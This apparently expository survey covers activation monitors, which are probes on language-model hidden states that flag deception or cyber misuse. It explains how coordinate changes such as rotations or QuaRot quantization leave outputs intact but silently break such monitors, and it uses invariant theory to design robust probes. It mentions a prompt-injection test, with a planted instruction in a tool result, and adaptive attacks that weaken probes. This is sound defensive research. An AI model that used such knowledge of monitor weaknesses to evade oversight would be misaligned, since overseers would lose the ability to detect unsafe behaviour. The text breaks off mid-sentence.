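# Basis-independent activation monitors: using invariant theory to detect unsafe behaviour inside neural networks

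## Activation monitors and the coordinates they read

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and checks the numbers inside the model for signs of unsafe behaviour, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. Google and Anthropic already run such monitors on models that the public uses. The numbers depend on a choice of coordinates, which can change without changing the model's output. Researchers are trying to build monitors that are basis-independent, meaning that their results do not depend on the choice of coordinate axes (the basis). Many of their methods come from invariant theory, the branch of algebra that studies quantities that stay the same when a family of transformations is applied to their inputs.

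### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state and written h. A hidden state with d entries, or coordinates, is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is large. For example, Bakker and Louizos (2026) monitored mid-sized open models with d between 2,048 and 4,096 in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

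Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the hidden state that monitors usually read is the residual stream. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a paper about software for running monitors on live traffic, describes it as the running sum to which every block of the network writes. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

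h after the layer = h before the layer + output of the layer

This view of a transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Capturing the right vector takes some care. vLLM, a popular engine for serving language models, keeps the sum in two separate parts for one common family of models, and Khatri warns that a naive capture picks up only what the latest block added.

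A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear, with one weight per coordinate and a constant b:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

To fit a linear probe, developers collect example conversations, label each as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and save the hidden states. They then adjust w and b until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A conversation has many tokens, so the monitor must combine their scores. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes a plain average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses a moving average, so that one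 odd token does not set off an alarm. Both papers also discuss more complex designs, but the coordinate problem is easiest to see in the linear probe.

Activation monitors are attractive mostly because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed h while writing its answer, so the monitor only has to compute the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. One pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

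*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary of that work, argues that attackers find internal states much harder to manipulate than outputs. That may be true, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) also describes a limit, in principle, on the advantage of probes over text monitors. The model computes h from the text by a fixed rule, so a monitor with all of the text and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as any probe.

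### From score to alarm

Operators set a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score passes it. A low threshold catches most misuse but also interrupts many people who have done nothing wrong. Raising it reduces both false alarms and detections. After an alarm, a probe in Khatri's library can stop the request, ideally before the next token, although on vLLM at least one more token usually gets out. Other systems send the conversation to a slower, more accurate classifier.

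The alternative to an activation monitor is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI point out that calling a second model at every step is slow and expensive, while their probe scores every token. Ideally, the score rises during a harmful request, falls if the model refuses, and rises again if the model later starts to help.

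Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If S⁺ is the score of a random harmful example and S⁻ that of a random harmless one, then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

so that guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The formula contains no threshold. This makes AUROC handy for comparing detectors, and it also means that a good AUROC can hide a useless alarm.

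Gao has a stark case. The monitored system was an AI agent that had just read a tool result with a planted malicious instruction in it, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry the instruction out. Its AUROC was 0.92. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. (The plan had called for at least 40 such cases, so Gao treats the test as slightly underpowered.)

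False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a monitor wrongly fires on 5% of checks and a harmless task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. Most of the experiments on coordinate changes report AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks examples, not how it would behave at a threshold with a false-alarm rate that an operator could tolerate.

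### Monitors in use

The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* argued that probes could compete with text classifiers. It also reported that the two kinds of monitor make unrelated mistakes, which is a reason to run both. By January 2026, companies were running both.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings when it deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their best probe performed about as well as a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They did better still with two thresholds, using the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and sending the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The probes were least reliable on unfamiliar input. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed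 the design.

Anthropic's system has a similar two-stage design. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the final decision uses a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). Cunningham and colleagues tested it in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, describes the same two stages as the model's safeguard against cyber misuse. In a benchmark where the model tries to build working attacks on a browser engine, the probe and classifier together flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

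Alfano and colleagues compared an activation probe with a text monitor, setting both to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the test set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages and the text monitor detected 72.7%. The probe is nonlinear and has a memory of earlier tokens, but with about 350,000 parameters it is much smaller than the model it monitors.

Each of these probes is specific to one model. Bakker and Louizos point out that a monitor's decision rule uses one model's coordinates, and that two models with hidden states of the same size can still use different bases. Developers may therefore have to collect labelled examples, choose a layer, and fit and check a probe again for each new model.

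### The coordinate problem

In a toy network whose hidden state has only two coordinates, a harmful input might produce h = (3, 1). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) and no constant term reads only the first coordinate, so its score is 1·3 + 0·1 = 3. If the threshold is 2, the probe flags the input.

Suppose we now rotate the coordinates by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), so h becomes (−1, 3). If we also rotate the weights that read from h, the network's outputs stay the same. For example, the network's readout is the final linear map from the hidden state to the scores of the possible next tokens. If the readout's row for one token was (2, 1), that token's score was 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. The rotated row is (−1, 2), which gives the same score, (−1)(−1) + 2·3 = 7. A reparameterization is a change like this one, which alters a network's weights and internal coordinates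 but not its outputs.

The probe is separate software and has not changed. Its old weights (1, 0) now give a score of −1, which does not trigger the alarm. Rotating the probe as well, to (0, 1), brings the score back to 3. The input and the model's behaviour are the same in both calculations.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, write the repair as a general rule. If g is the change of coordinates and f the old probe, the moved probe is

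f′ = f∘g⁻¹

which means: undo the change, then apply the old probe. Every input keeps its score, because f′(g(h)) = f(g⁻¹(g(h))) = f(h). The rule does need somebody to know g. In the toy network that is trivial, but two companies that train two models from scratch have no such record.

Lee and Kondor start from a thought experiment. Suppose that two language models, A and B, produce identical outputs on all inputs. They may still differ in architecture, in the random numbers from which training started and in every learned weight. Anything that an observer could learn from A's behaviour, the same observer could learn from B's. One would therefore expect a good probe on A to have a counterpart on B. But if the hidden states of the two models can look quite different, what may a detector legitimately depend on? A detector that flags an input in A and passes the same input in B is responding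 to something that makes no difference to anything either model will ever do. (The premise is strong. The outputs have to agree on every possible input, so a model that behaves well only in tests is no twin of one that behaves well everywhere.)

If researchers allow only probes of some restricted form, a property can look easy to detect in one coordinate system and undetectable in another, although the information is the same in both. A company trains and runs its probe on the same fixed weights, without rotating anything in between, so an engineer might doubt that this matters. Lee and Kondor reply that fixing the weights does not make their coordinates part of the information the network represents.

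This seems right as an argument about what a probe's success proves. It is weaker as a warning to an engineer who runs a fixed probe on a fixed model, because the probe works or fails regardless. The practical worry begins when the model changes, but those changes are seldom pure rotations, since an update normally alters the model's behaviour as well as its coordinates.

Physicists have met the abstract problem before, and Villar and Hogg (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call it a passive symmetry. Recording data requires arbitrary choices, such as units or axes, and each choice brings an exact symmetry because the world does not depend on it. The parallel with hidden states is imperfect because training, rather than an investigator, sets their axes, and it may favour some directions over others. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have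 no special significance, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that in trained models they do. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. The axes of a real network can therefore reflect how it was trained, even where a rotated copy would produce exactly the same text.

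### Groups, actions and orbits

Three terms from algebra make the toy example precise. A group is a set of reversible transformations that is closed under composition, so that doing one after another always amounts to a transformation already in the set. The quarter turns of the plane form a group. With R for the rotation by 90 degrees and I for the transformation that leaves everything in place, it is

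G = {I, R, R², R³}, where R⁴ = I

Two quarter turns make a half turn, and three more quarter turns undo the first.

An action is a rule by which the members of a group move the points of some space. I has to leave every point where it is, and doing two transformations in turn has to give the same result as their composition:

(g₂g₁)·h = g₂·(g₁·h)

In the example, R takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and then to (−3, −1), and the half turn R² takes (3, 1) to (−3, −1) directly. One group can act on several spaces at once. Here it acts on the hidden states and also on the probes, with each group element g sending a probe f to f∘g⁻¹.

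The orbit of a point is everything that the group can turn it into:

G·h = {g·h : g in G} = {(3, 1), (−1, 3), (−3, −1), (1, −3)}

If the group contained rotations by every angle, the orbit would be a full circle of radius √10. The right group for a real transformer depends on which changes of coordinates its architecture allows.

The frozen probe (1, 0) gives the four points of this orbit the scores 3, −1, −3 and 1, although each point could be the hidden state of the same input in an equivalent network. Which quantities stay the same under a change of coordinates? The squared length of h does in this example, since 3² + 1² and (−1)² + 3² both equal 10, but it is far from obvious that length helps detect deception. It is also unclear whether a detector that uses only such unchanged quantities deserves more trust than an ordinary probe. A change of axes could not defeat it, but long prompts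 and adaptive attackers still might, and a quantity that is constant along a whole orbit may have lost the information that distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones.

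## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's outputs unchanged

The toy network's outputs stayed the same under a quarter turn because the weights that read the hidden state were rotated with it. A transformer has many parts that read and write vectors, with nonlinear steps in between, and some of those steps allow far fewer coordinate changes than others if the outputs are to stay the same. The group of coordinate changes that matters for a monitor therefore depends on where in the network the monitor reads.

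### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token m's query with token n's key determines how much m draws on n. What m receives is n's value, which a fourth matrix, W_O, writes into the residual stream. The score for the pair is

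score(m, n) = (W_Q h_m)·(W_K h_n) = h_mᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_n

so the two matrices matter only through their product. Take any invertible matrix M and replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. The product becomes W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K, the middle cancels, and every score stays the same. In the simplest case, this doubles all the queries and halves all the keys. Values work the same way: N W_V and W_O N⁻¹ have the same product as before. If a head's vectors have k coordinates, M and N can be anything in GL(k), the group of all invertible linear maps on k coordinates. The order of the heads is arbitrary too, since the model adds up their outputs.

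Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that no further changes of coordinates within the attention step leave the outputs unchanged, provided that the matrix products have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. Both conditions hold for almost any randomly initialised weights.

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which narrows this freedom. It marks a token's place in the text by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key, through angles that grow with its position. A rotation R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, now stands in the middle of the score:

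score(m, n) = h_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K h_n

M cancels only if Mᵀ commutes with R at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the changes of coordinates that meet this condition rotate and stretch each pair of coordinates separately. That leaves k free numbers per head instead of k². *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports the same reduction. Nothing stands between the value and output matrices, so they still allow any change of coordinates in GL(k).

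Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, derived the same groups and tested them on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes within these groups preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes outside them produced large errors. A monitor that reads values directly from a head therefore has few stable quantities to rely on, because a map in GL(k) can alter every length and angle without changing the outputs.

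### MLP neurons

After attention, each layer passes the hidden state through an MLP, a small network with two steps. A matrix W₁ computes a long list of numbers, the neurons. A function σ then acts on each neuron separately, and a second matrix W₂ turns the result into an update for the residual stream:

update = W₂ σ(W₁h)

Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the network's outputs if we reorder the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way. But rotating the neurons' values before applying σ and rotating them back afterwards can change the outputs. For example, let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let two neurons hold (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we apply a quarter turn first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and turning back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

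Some choices of σ allow further changes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list the known cases in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, an S-shaped function, one can flip the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights. Many current models have a gated MLP, which multiplies σ(W_gate h) by a second vector, W_up h, neuron by neuron. In a gated MLP, one can multiply a row of W_up by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of the output matrix by the same number. Other changes can be possible by accident. For example, if a ReLU neuron never switches on, its weights can be altered without affecting the outputs. But none of the standard changes mixes one neuron with another, so a monitor that reads single MLP neurons only has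 to account for their numbering and scale.

### The residual stream

Every head and every MLP reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a change of coordinates here has to pass through all of them. The main obstacle is normalization. Before a block reads h, most current models apply RMSNorm, which rescales h to a fixed length. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, write the plain version as

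RMSNorm(h) = h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Let Q be in O(d), the group of rotations and reflections, which means that QᵀQ = I. Such a map preserves length, so it makes no difference whether we normalize first or rotate first:

RMSNorm(Qh) = Qh / ‖Qh‖ = Q RMSNorm(h)

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and unequal gains do not commute with rotation. We can fix this by folding the gains into the next matrix. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the block computes W_in D RMSNorm(h), so we can replace W_in with W_in D and set the gains to 1.

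After that, rotating the whole model takes four replacements:

- each token's starting vector e becomes Qe;
- each matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_in Qᵀ;
- each matrix W_out that writes to it becomes Q W_out, and any bias added there also gets multiplied by Q;
- the readout U becomes UQᵀ.

A token's hidden state is now Qh instead of h, and normalization gives Q RMSNorm(h). The reading matrix then gives W_in QᵀQ RMSNorm(h) = W_in RMSNorm(h), so the heads and neurons receive the same inputs as before. Their update is multiplied by Q, which makes the new hidden state Qh + Q·update = Q(h + update). The same thing happens at every layer until the readout cancels Q, so the model produces the same text even though every hidden state in the stream has changed.

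The addition is also why all layers share one Q. If a layer wrote its update in different coordinates, the sum would mix two coordinate systems. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that each layer can have its own rotation only if there is an extra matrix on every skip connection, the path that carries h past a block.

Stretching along one axis does not leave the outputs unchanged, because it changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for making models narrower, needs general invertible maps, which can include such stretches, so it splits each map into a rotation, which it applies before RMSNorm, and a remainder, which it applies afterwards. Multiplying every embedding and every update by the same positive factor does leave the outputs almost exactly unchanged, because RMSNorm divides the factor out, apart from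 the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. The length of a hidden state in the stream therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, but angles between states and ratios of their lengths do not.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales. Subtracting the mean removes exactly the part of h that lies along the all-ones vector **1** = (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation or reflection commutes with this step only if it maps **1** to itself or to −**1**. Van Nierop describes the normalized states as lying on a sphere inside the space perpendicular to **1**, with only the rotations of that smaller space remaining. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and describes SliceGPT's solution, which is to subtract the mean where each block writes instead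 of where the next one reads. This turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and restores all of O(d).

In a model where every block and the readout sit behind a LayerNorm, the part of h along **1** has no effect on any later computation, but the score of a linear probe on the raw stream may still depend on it.

For a model with 4,096 coordinates in the stream and 128 in each head, the freedoms have these sizes:

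| Where | Changes that preserve the outputs | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | GL(128) | 16,384 per head |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | Rotate and stretch each pair of coordinates | 128 per head |
| Values and output | GL(128) | 16,384 per head |
| Gated MLP | Reorder the neurons, scale each one | 1 per neuron |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | O(4096) and one common scale | About 8.4 million for the whole model |

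Redundant parameters make up a small share of a model's weights. For the smallest GPT-2, van Nierop counts 1,473,409 out of 117 million, or 1.3%. Wang and Wang's "complete" group gives just over 1.1 million for a model of similar size. The attention heads alone contribute about that many, so this count seems to leave out changes to the coordinates of the residual stream, which are the ones that matter for most monitors.

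### Equal outputs and the final hidden state

So far we have started from one network and altered its weights. In a thought experiment, Lee and Kondor instead start with two models whose outputs always agree, and work out what must be true of each model's last hidden state, the one that the readout receives.

Call the final hidden states of models A and B on input x a(x) and b(x), each with d coordinates. The readout matrices are U and V, with one row per token and no bias. The theorem has three assumptions:

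- Ua(x) = Vb(x) for every x in some set of inputs, so all the logits (the scores of the possible next tokens) agree;
- the vectors a(x) span the d-dimensional space, meaning that they do not all lie in some smaller subspace;
- U and V both have rank d, so neither readout is blind to any direction.

It follows that there is exactly one invertible matrix G with b(x) = Ga(x) for every x in the set, and that U = VG. The proof needs only basic linear algebra:

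1. Since U has rank d, it has d linearly independent rows. Collect them in a square matrix U_d, and collect the rows of V for the same tokens in V_d.
2. The rows of V_d are independent too. Suppose that some weighted sum of them is zero. Its dot product with b(x) is then zero for every x. Because the logits agree, the same weighted sum of the rows of U_d has zero dot product with every a(x). The a(x) span the space, so that sum must itself be the zero vector. The rows of U_d are independent, so all the weights are zero.
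3. Both square matrices are therefore invertible. Equal logits for the chosen tokens mean V_d b(x) = U_d a(x), so b(x) = V_d⁻¹U_d a(x). Set G = V_d⁻¹U_d, which is invertible because both factors are.
4. No other matrix works. If G′ did, (G − G′)a(x) would be zero for every x, and a linear map that sends a spanning set to zero is zero everywhere.
5. For any token, let u and v be its rows in U and V. Then u·a(x) = v·Ga(x) = (Gᵀv)·a(x) for every x. By spanning again, u = Gᵀv, and all the rows together give U = VG.

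The toy network's hidden state was (3, 1) and its readout row was (2, 1), so its logit was 7. If we double the first coordinate and halve its weight, the logit is still 1·6 + 1·1 = 7. Stretching the hidden state, like rotating it, therefore leaves the output of a linear readout unchanged when the weights are adjusted to compensate.

G relates the two models only on the set of inputs the theorem covers. If two models agree on a batch of test prompts but differ on other inputs, the theorem implies nothing about their hidden states on those other inputs. The models also need the same number of coordinates. Under these assumptions, the table of logits, with a row for each token and a column for each input, has rank exactly d. A wider model can produce the same table only if its final states do not span all of its dimensions.

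One refinement brings the theorem closer to real models by requiring only that the networks' probabilities agree, not their logits. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives the same output when a constant is added to every logit. Lee and Kondor therefore subtract one token's logit from all the others and apply the theorem to the differences, assuming that these still cover every direction. The hidden states are again related by an invertible linear map, and the only new freedom is that one can add the same vector to every readout row.

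The second refinement is a readout bias, so that the logit is u·h + β. Append a 1 to every hidden state and β to every row, and this becomes an ordinary readout in d + 1 dimensions. The resulting linear map has to keep the last coordinate equal to 1, which leaves

b(x) = Ga(x) + t

with a constant shift t that B's biases absorb. Without a bias there is no shift. Lee and Kondor take the larger group, Aff(d), which contains all invertible linear maps with or without a shift, as the one that probes should respect. Their classification of polynomial probes rests on that choice.

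### Models that only nearly agree

No two separately trained models agree exactly. Lee and Kondor's approximate version supposes that the vectors of logits Ua(x) and Vb(x) differ by at most ε in length, as a root mean square over the inputs. Since V has full rank, it has a pseudoinverse V⁺ with V⁺V = I. Put G = V⁺U, and then

b(x) − Ga(x) = V⁺(Vb(x) − Ua(x))

so the typical gap between the hidden states is at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of V, the least amount by which V stretches any direction. If σ is 0.1, a gap of 1 in the logits allows a gap of 10 in the hidden states. Directions that the readout barely uses are the ones that the outputs hardly constrain, and nothing stops a probe from relying on them. The approximate result does not even guarantee that G is invertible.

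The exact result closely resembles an earlier one in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020). They showed that for a large family of models, including models of text, images and audio, the function a model computes determines its representation up to a linear map, and they supported this with simulated and real data. Lee and Kondor's main addition is to use this ambiguity to decide which probes are legitimate.

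More worryingly, two models' outputs can be very close while their hidden states remain quite different. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves this using models whose readout vectors grow with a parameter ρ. As ρ increases, the probability that both models assign to the same answer for each input approaches 1, so the divergence between their output distributions goes to zero regardless of their other differences.

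Two models can have nearly identical outputs without their hidden states being related by a linear map. In a one-dimensional example, two tokens have readout weights ρ and −ρ. On four inputs, model A has hidden states 1, 2, −1 and −2, and model B has 2, 1, −1 and −2. Both models give the same token the higher probability on each input, and with ρ = 10 the other token's probability is at most about two in a billion. But no linear map turns A's states into B's, because it would have to double the first state and halve the second.

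This is consistent with the bound ε/σ, which depends on how closely the logits agree. On the first input, A's logits are 10 and −10 and B's are 20 and −20. These are far apart, but softmax turns them into almost identical probabilities. If a new version of a model gives nearly the same probabilities as the old one, a developer cannot conclude that the old probe needs only a linear correction.

### Why normalization leaves only rotations

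Aff(d) may be too large a group. The readout theorem allows any invertible G, but it doesn't account for how the final hidden states are produced. In most current models, they come from RMSNorm. With the gains folded into the readout, every a(x) and b(x) lies on the unit sphere. Dividing a vector by its length commutes with orthogonal matrices, though not with invertible matrices in general. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this fact as a lemma.

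Combine this with b(x) = Ga(x). Both sides have length 1, so for every input

a(x)ᵀ (GᵀG − I) a(x) = 0

The matrix S = GᵀG − I is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. Each hidden state gives one linear equation in these entries. If enough of the equations are independent, the only solution is S = 0. Then GᵀG = I, so G is a rotation or a reflection.

Even if the states span the space, G can preserve their lengths without preserving the angles between them. In two dimensions, suppose that the only states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that G leaves the first unchanged and sends the second to (0.6, 0.8). Both states keep their length of 1, but the angle between them changes, so G is not a rotation. If we add a third state, (0.6, 0.8), G sends it to (1.08, 0.64), whose squared length is about 1.58 instead of 1, which rules out this G. In two dimensions, three suitable states are enough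 to ensure that G preserves all lengths and angles. With d = 4,096, at least 8,390,656 states are needed. That many tokens are easy to collect, but their states must also be varied enough. If the states lie mostly in a few directions, the data will constrain G only in those directions.

The shift t must also be zero. If Ga + t has length 1 for every a on the sphere, then so does −Ga + t, because −a is on the sphere too. The two squared lengths differ by 4t·Ga, so t·Ga is zero for every a, and t = 0 because G is invertible. For models with a final RMSNorm, requiring equal outputs on varied data therefore restricts the changes of coordinates of the normalized state to O(d), which has fewer than half as many dimensions as Aff(d).

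The advantage of Lee and Kondor's choice of Aff(d) is that a family of probes stable under Aff(d) is also stable under every subgroup, and Aff(d) covers models whose final states do not lie on a sphere. But requiring stability under Aff(d) rules out detectors that compare angles between final states, even though those angles are always the same in two equivalent RMSNorm models.

The argument applies to the state after normalization. In the residual stream just before normalization, equal outputs allow b(x) = c(x)Qa(x), where c(x) is any positive number and may vary with the input. Equal outputs therefore fix the angles between these states but not their lengths.

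There is no such theorem for middle layers. Lee and Kondor leave the question open and suggest that the symmetries there may be weaker, richer or only approximate. Because the stream can be rotated without changing the outputs, a middle layer has at least O(d) freedom, and possibly far more. For example, networks A and B could produce identical outputs even though A copies a fact from an earlier token at layer 10 and B copies it at layer 20. At layer 15, A's state at the current token would depend on the fact and B's would not. No function of B's state could then reproduce A's, so a probe for that fact at layer 15 in A would have no counterpart in B at the same layer and token.

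### Compression methods that rotate the hidden state

Engineers already rotate hidden states to make models smaller. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them to a coarse grid. A few hidden coordinates, called outliers, are much larger than the rest, and a grid wide enough to hold them is too coarse for the others.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotate the residual stream so that no coordinate stands out. They use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 before scaling, with random sign changes. Suppose we round the vector (10, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2) to a grid with seven steps on each side of zero. Each step has to be about 1.43 for the grid to reach 10, so the last three numbers round to zero, for a total squared error of 0.29. A Hadamard rotation turns the vector into (5.15, 4.55, 5.25, 5.05). A step of 0.75 is then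 enough, and the squared error falls to about 0.05.

QuaRot builds the rotation into the weights, so in exact arithmetic the rotated model has the same outputs as the original, and any loss comes from rounding. With weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. At 6 or 8 bits, QuaRot calls the result lossless. Rotary heads allow fewer changes of coordinates, and this limits QuaRot too. It can fold a rotation of the values into the weights, but position encoding comes between the query and key matrices, so it rotates the query and key vectors while the model is running.

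SliceGPT rotates the stream to make the model smaller. It lines up the coordinates with the directions in which the hidden states vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. The rotation leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the deletion changes them. After losing up to 25% of its parameters, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its original accuracy on the test tasks, while Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 90%.

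A monitor can realistically break this way without anyone retraining the model. Suppose one team fits a probe w to the original weights and another team then serves a QuaRot version. The hidden state is now Qh, so the old probe computes w·Qh. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, this score typically has a size of only 1/64 of ‖w‖‖h‖ and is almost unrelated to the original score. Somebody knows Q in this case, and replacing w with Qw restores every score up to rounding, so the danger is mostly that the teams don't tell each other about the change.

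### Axes that training favours

The coordinates of a trained model look different from those of a randomly rotated one, even if every rotation of the stream is equally good for the model. Ashkboos and colleagues plotted the inputs to an MLP in the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B and found large outliers in particular coordinates of the downloaded model, which disappeared after QuaRot's rotation. If the original axes had been arbitrary, another rotation should have made little difference.

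Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reported favoured axes in 2023 and suspected that the Adam optimizer caused them. Adam could do so because its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the whole path of training. Adam divides each coordinate of the step by the recent size of the gradient in that coordinate. On a first step, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a step proportional to (1, 0). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Adam takes a step proportional to (1, 1), which is about 1.4 times as long. This makes Adam a plausible cause, but it does not show that Adam produces the outliers in large models.

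Later evidence is mixed. *DFRot* (2024) studied rare tokens with massive activations, meaning a few enormous values in their hidden states, and found that rotation barely reduced the rounding error for them. For most tokens, then, the outliers owe a lot to the choice of axes, but these extreme states remain awkward in any coordinates that the study tried. In the other direction, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that small models trained from different random starts differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation, which is hard to square with strongly favoured axes. (One of McCann's measures, the distance of the fitted rotation from the identity, would come out almost the same if the models had merely renumbered their axes.)

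Rotation preserves the outputs even when training favours certain axes, but training then produces some points of an orbit much more often than others. A probe that relies on a few individual coordinates might therefore work on several models trained in the same way, although a rotation could still make it fail.

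## Three meanings of basis independence

Researchers use "basis-independent" and "invariant" for three different kinds of protection against a change of coordinates. An invariant score stays the same without any change to the monitor. With an equivariant training procedure, refitting the probe to the same examples in the new coordinates restores every score. A stable probe family guarantees only that some probe in the family gives the old scores in the new coordinates.

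### Scores, training procedures and families

Let G be a group of coordinate changes and g any member of it. A score s is invariant under G if

s(g·h) = s(h) for every h and every g

The squared length of h, for example, is invariant under rotations and reflections. Some scores also use an anchor, a fixed reference example with hidden state a. For these scores, g must act on both inputs, so invariance means s(g·h, g·a) = s(h, a). The distance between h and a satisfies this equation for rotations and shifts, but only if the operator recomputes a after the change.

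A training procedure T takes a set D of labelled hidden states and returns a probe. Write g·D for the same examples, with the same labels, in the new coordinates. T is equivariant under G if

T(g·D) = T(D)∘g⁻¹

so that the refitted probe gives g·h exactly the score that the old probe gave h. Blum-Smith and Villar (2022), in *Machine learning and invariant theory*, define equivariance for any function as f(g·v) = g·f(v). Here v is a dataset and f(v) is a probe.

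Finally, a family F of probes is stable under G if

f in F implies f∘g⁻¹ in F, for every g

Lee and Kondor require this property and prove that, under Aff(d), the only nonzero finite-dimensional spaces of probes that have it are the spaces of polynomials up to some fixed degree.

Linear probes show that the three properties are distinct. The family of all functions w·h + b is stable under every invertible linear map and every shift, but a single probe is invariant under rotations only if w is zero. Whether training is equivariant depends on how one picks w. If two teams search this family with different training methods, one may recover its old scores by refitting after a change of coordinates while the other does not.

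Probes that read a single coordinate are an unstable family, because a 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which read two coordinates. Lee and Kondor tested a quadratic version of this in 64 dimensions, using one probe with every product of two coordinates and another with only 50 terms. Over 20 random affine changes, the full probe, transformed by the rule f∘g⁻¹, reproduced its scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, restricted to its original 50 terms, had an average R² of −18.3, while guessing the mean would give 0.

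If a training procedure T is equivariant, the set of all its possible outputs is stable, because whenever T returns f on some dataset, it returns f∘g⁻¹ on the dataset moved by g. A procedure that uses only invariant quantities is equivariant. However, a stable set of outputs does not imply equivariant training, and an equivariant procedure need not use only invariant quantities.

People who report on probes usually also want to make claims about the fitted probe. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, require the procedure to be equivariant and the claim to be invariant. "The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.9" is invariant, since AUROC depends only on the scores. "The probe relies mostly on coordinate 17" is not invariant, though they accept that such a statement can be true of one trained model. Anyone who attributes it to more than that training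 run should first show that it holds across random seeds and runs.

### Which changes each training procedure respects

Suppose the new hidden state is h′ = Ah + t, with A invertible. A probe keeps all its scores if its weights and constant become

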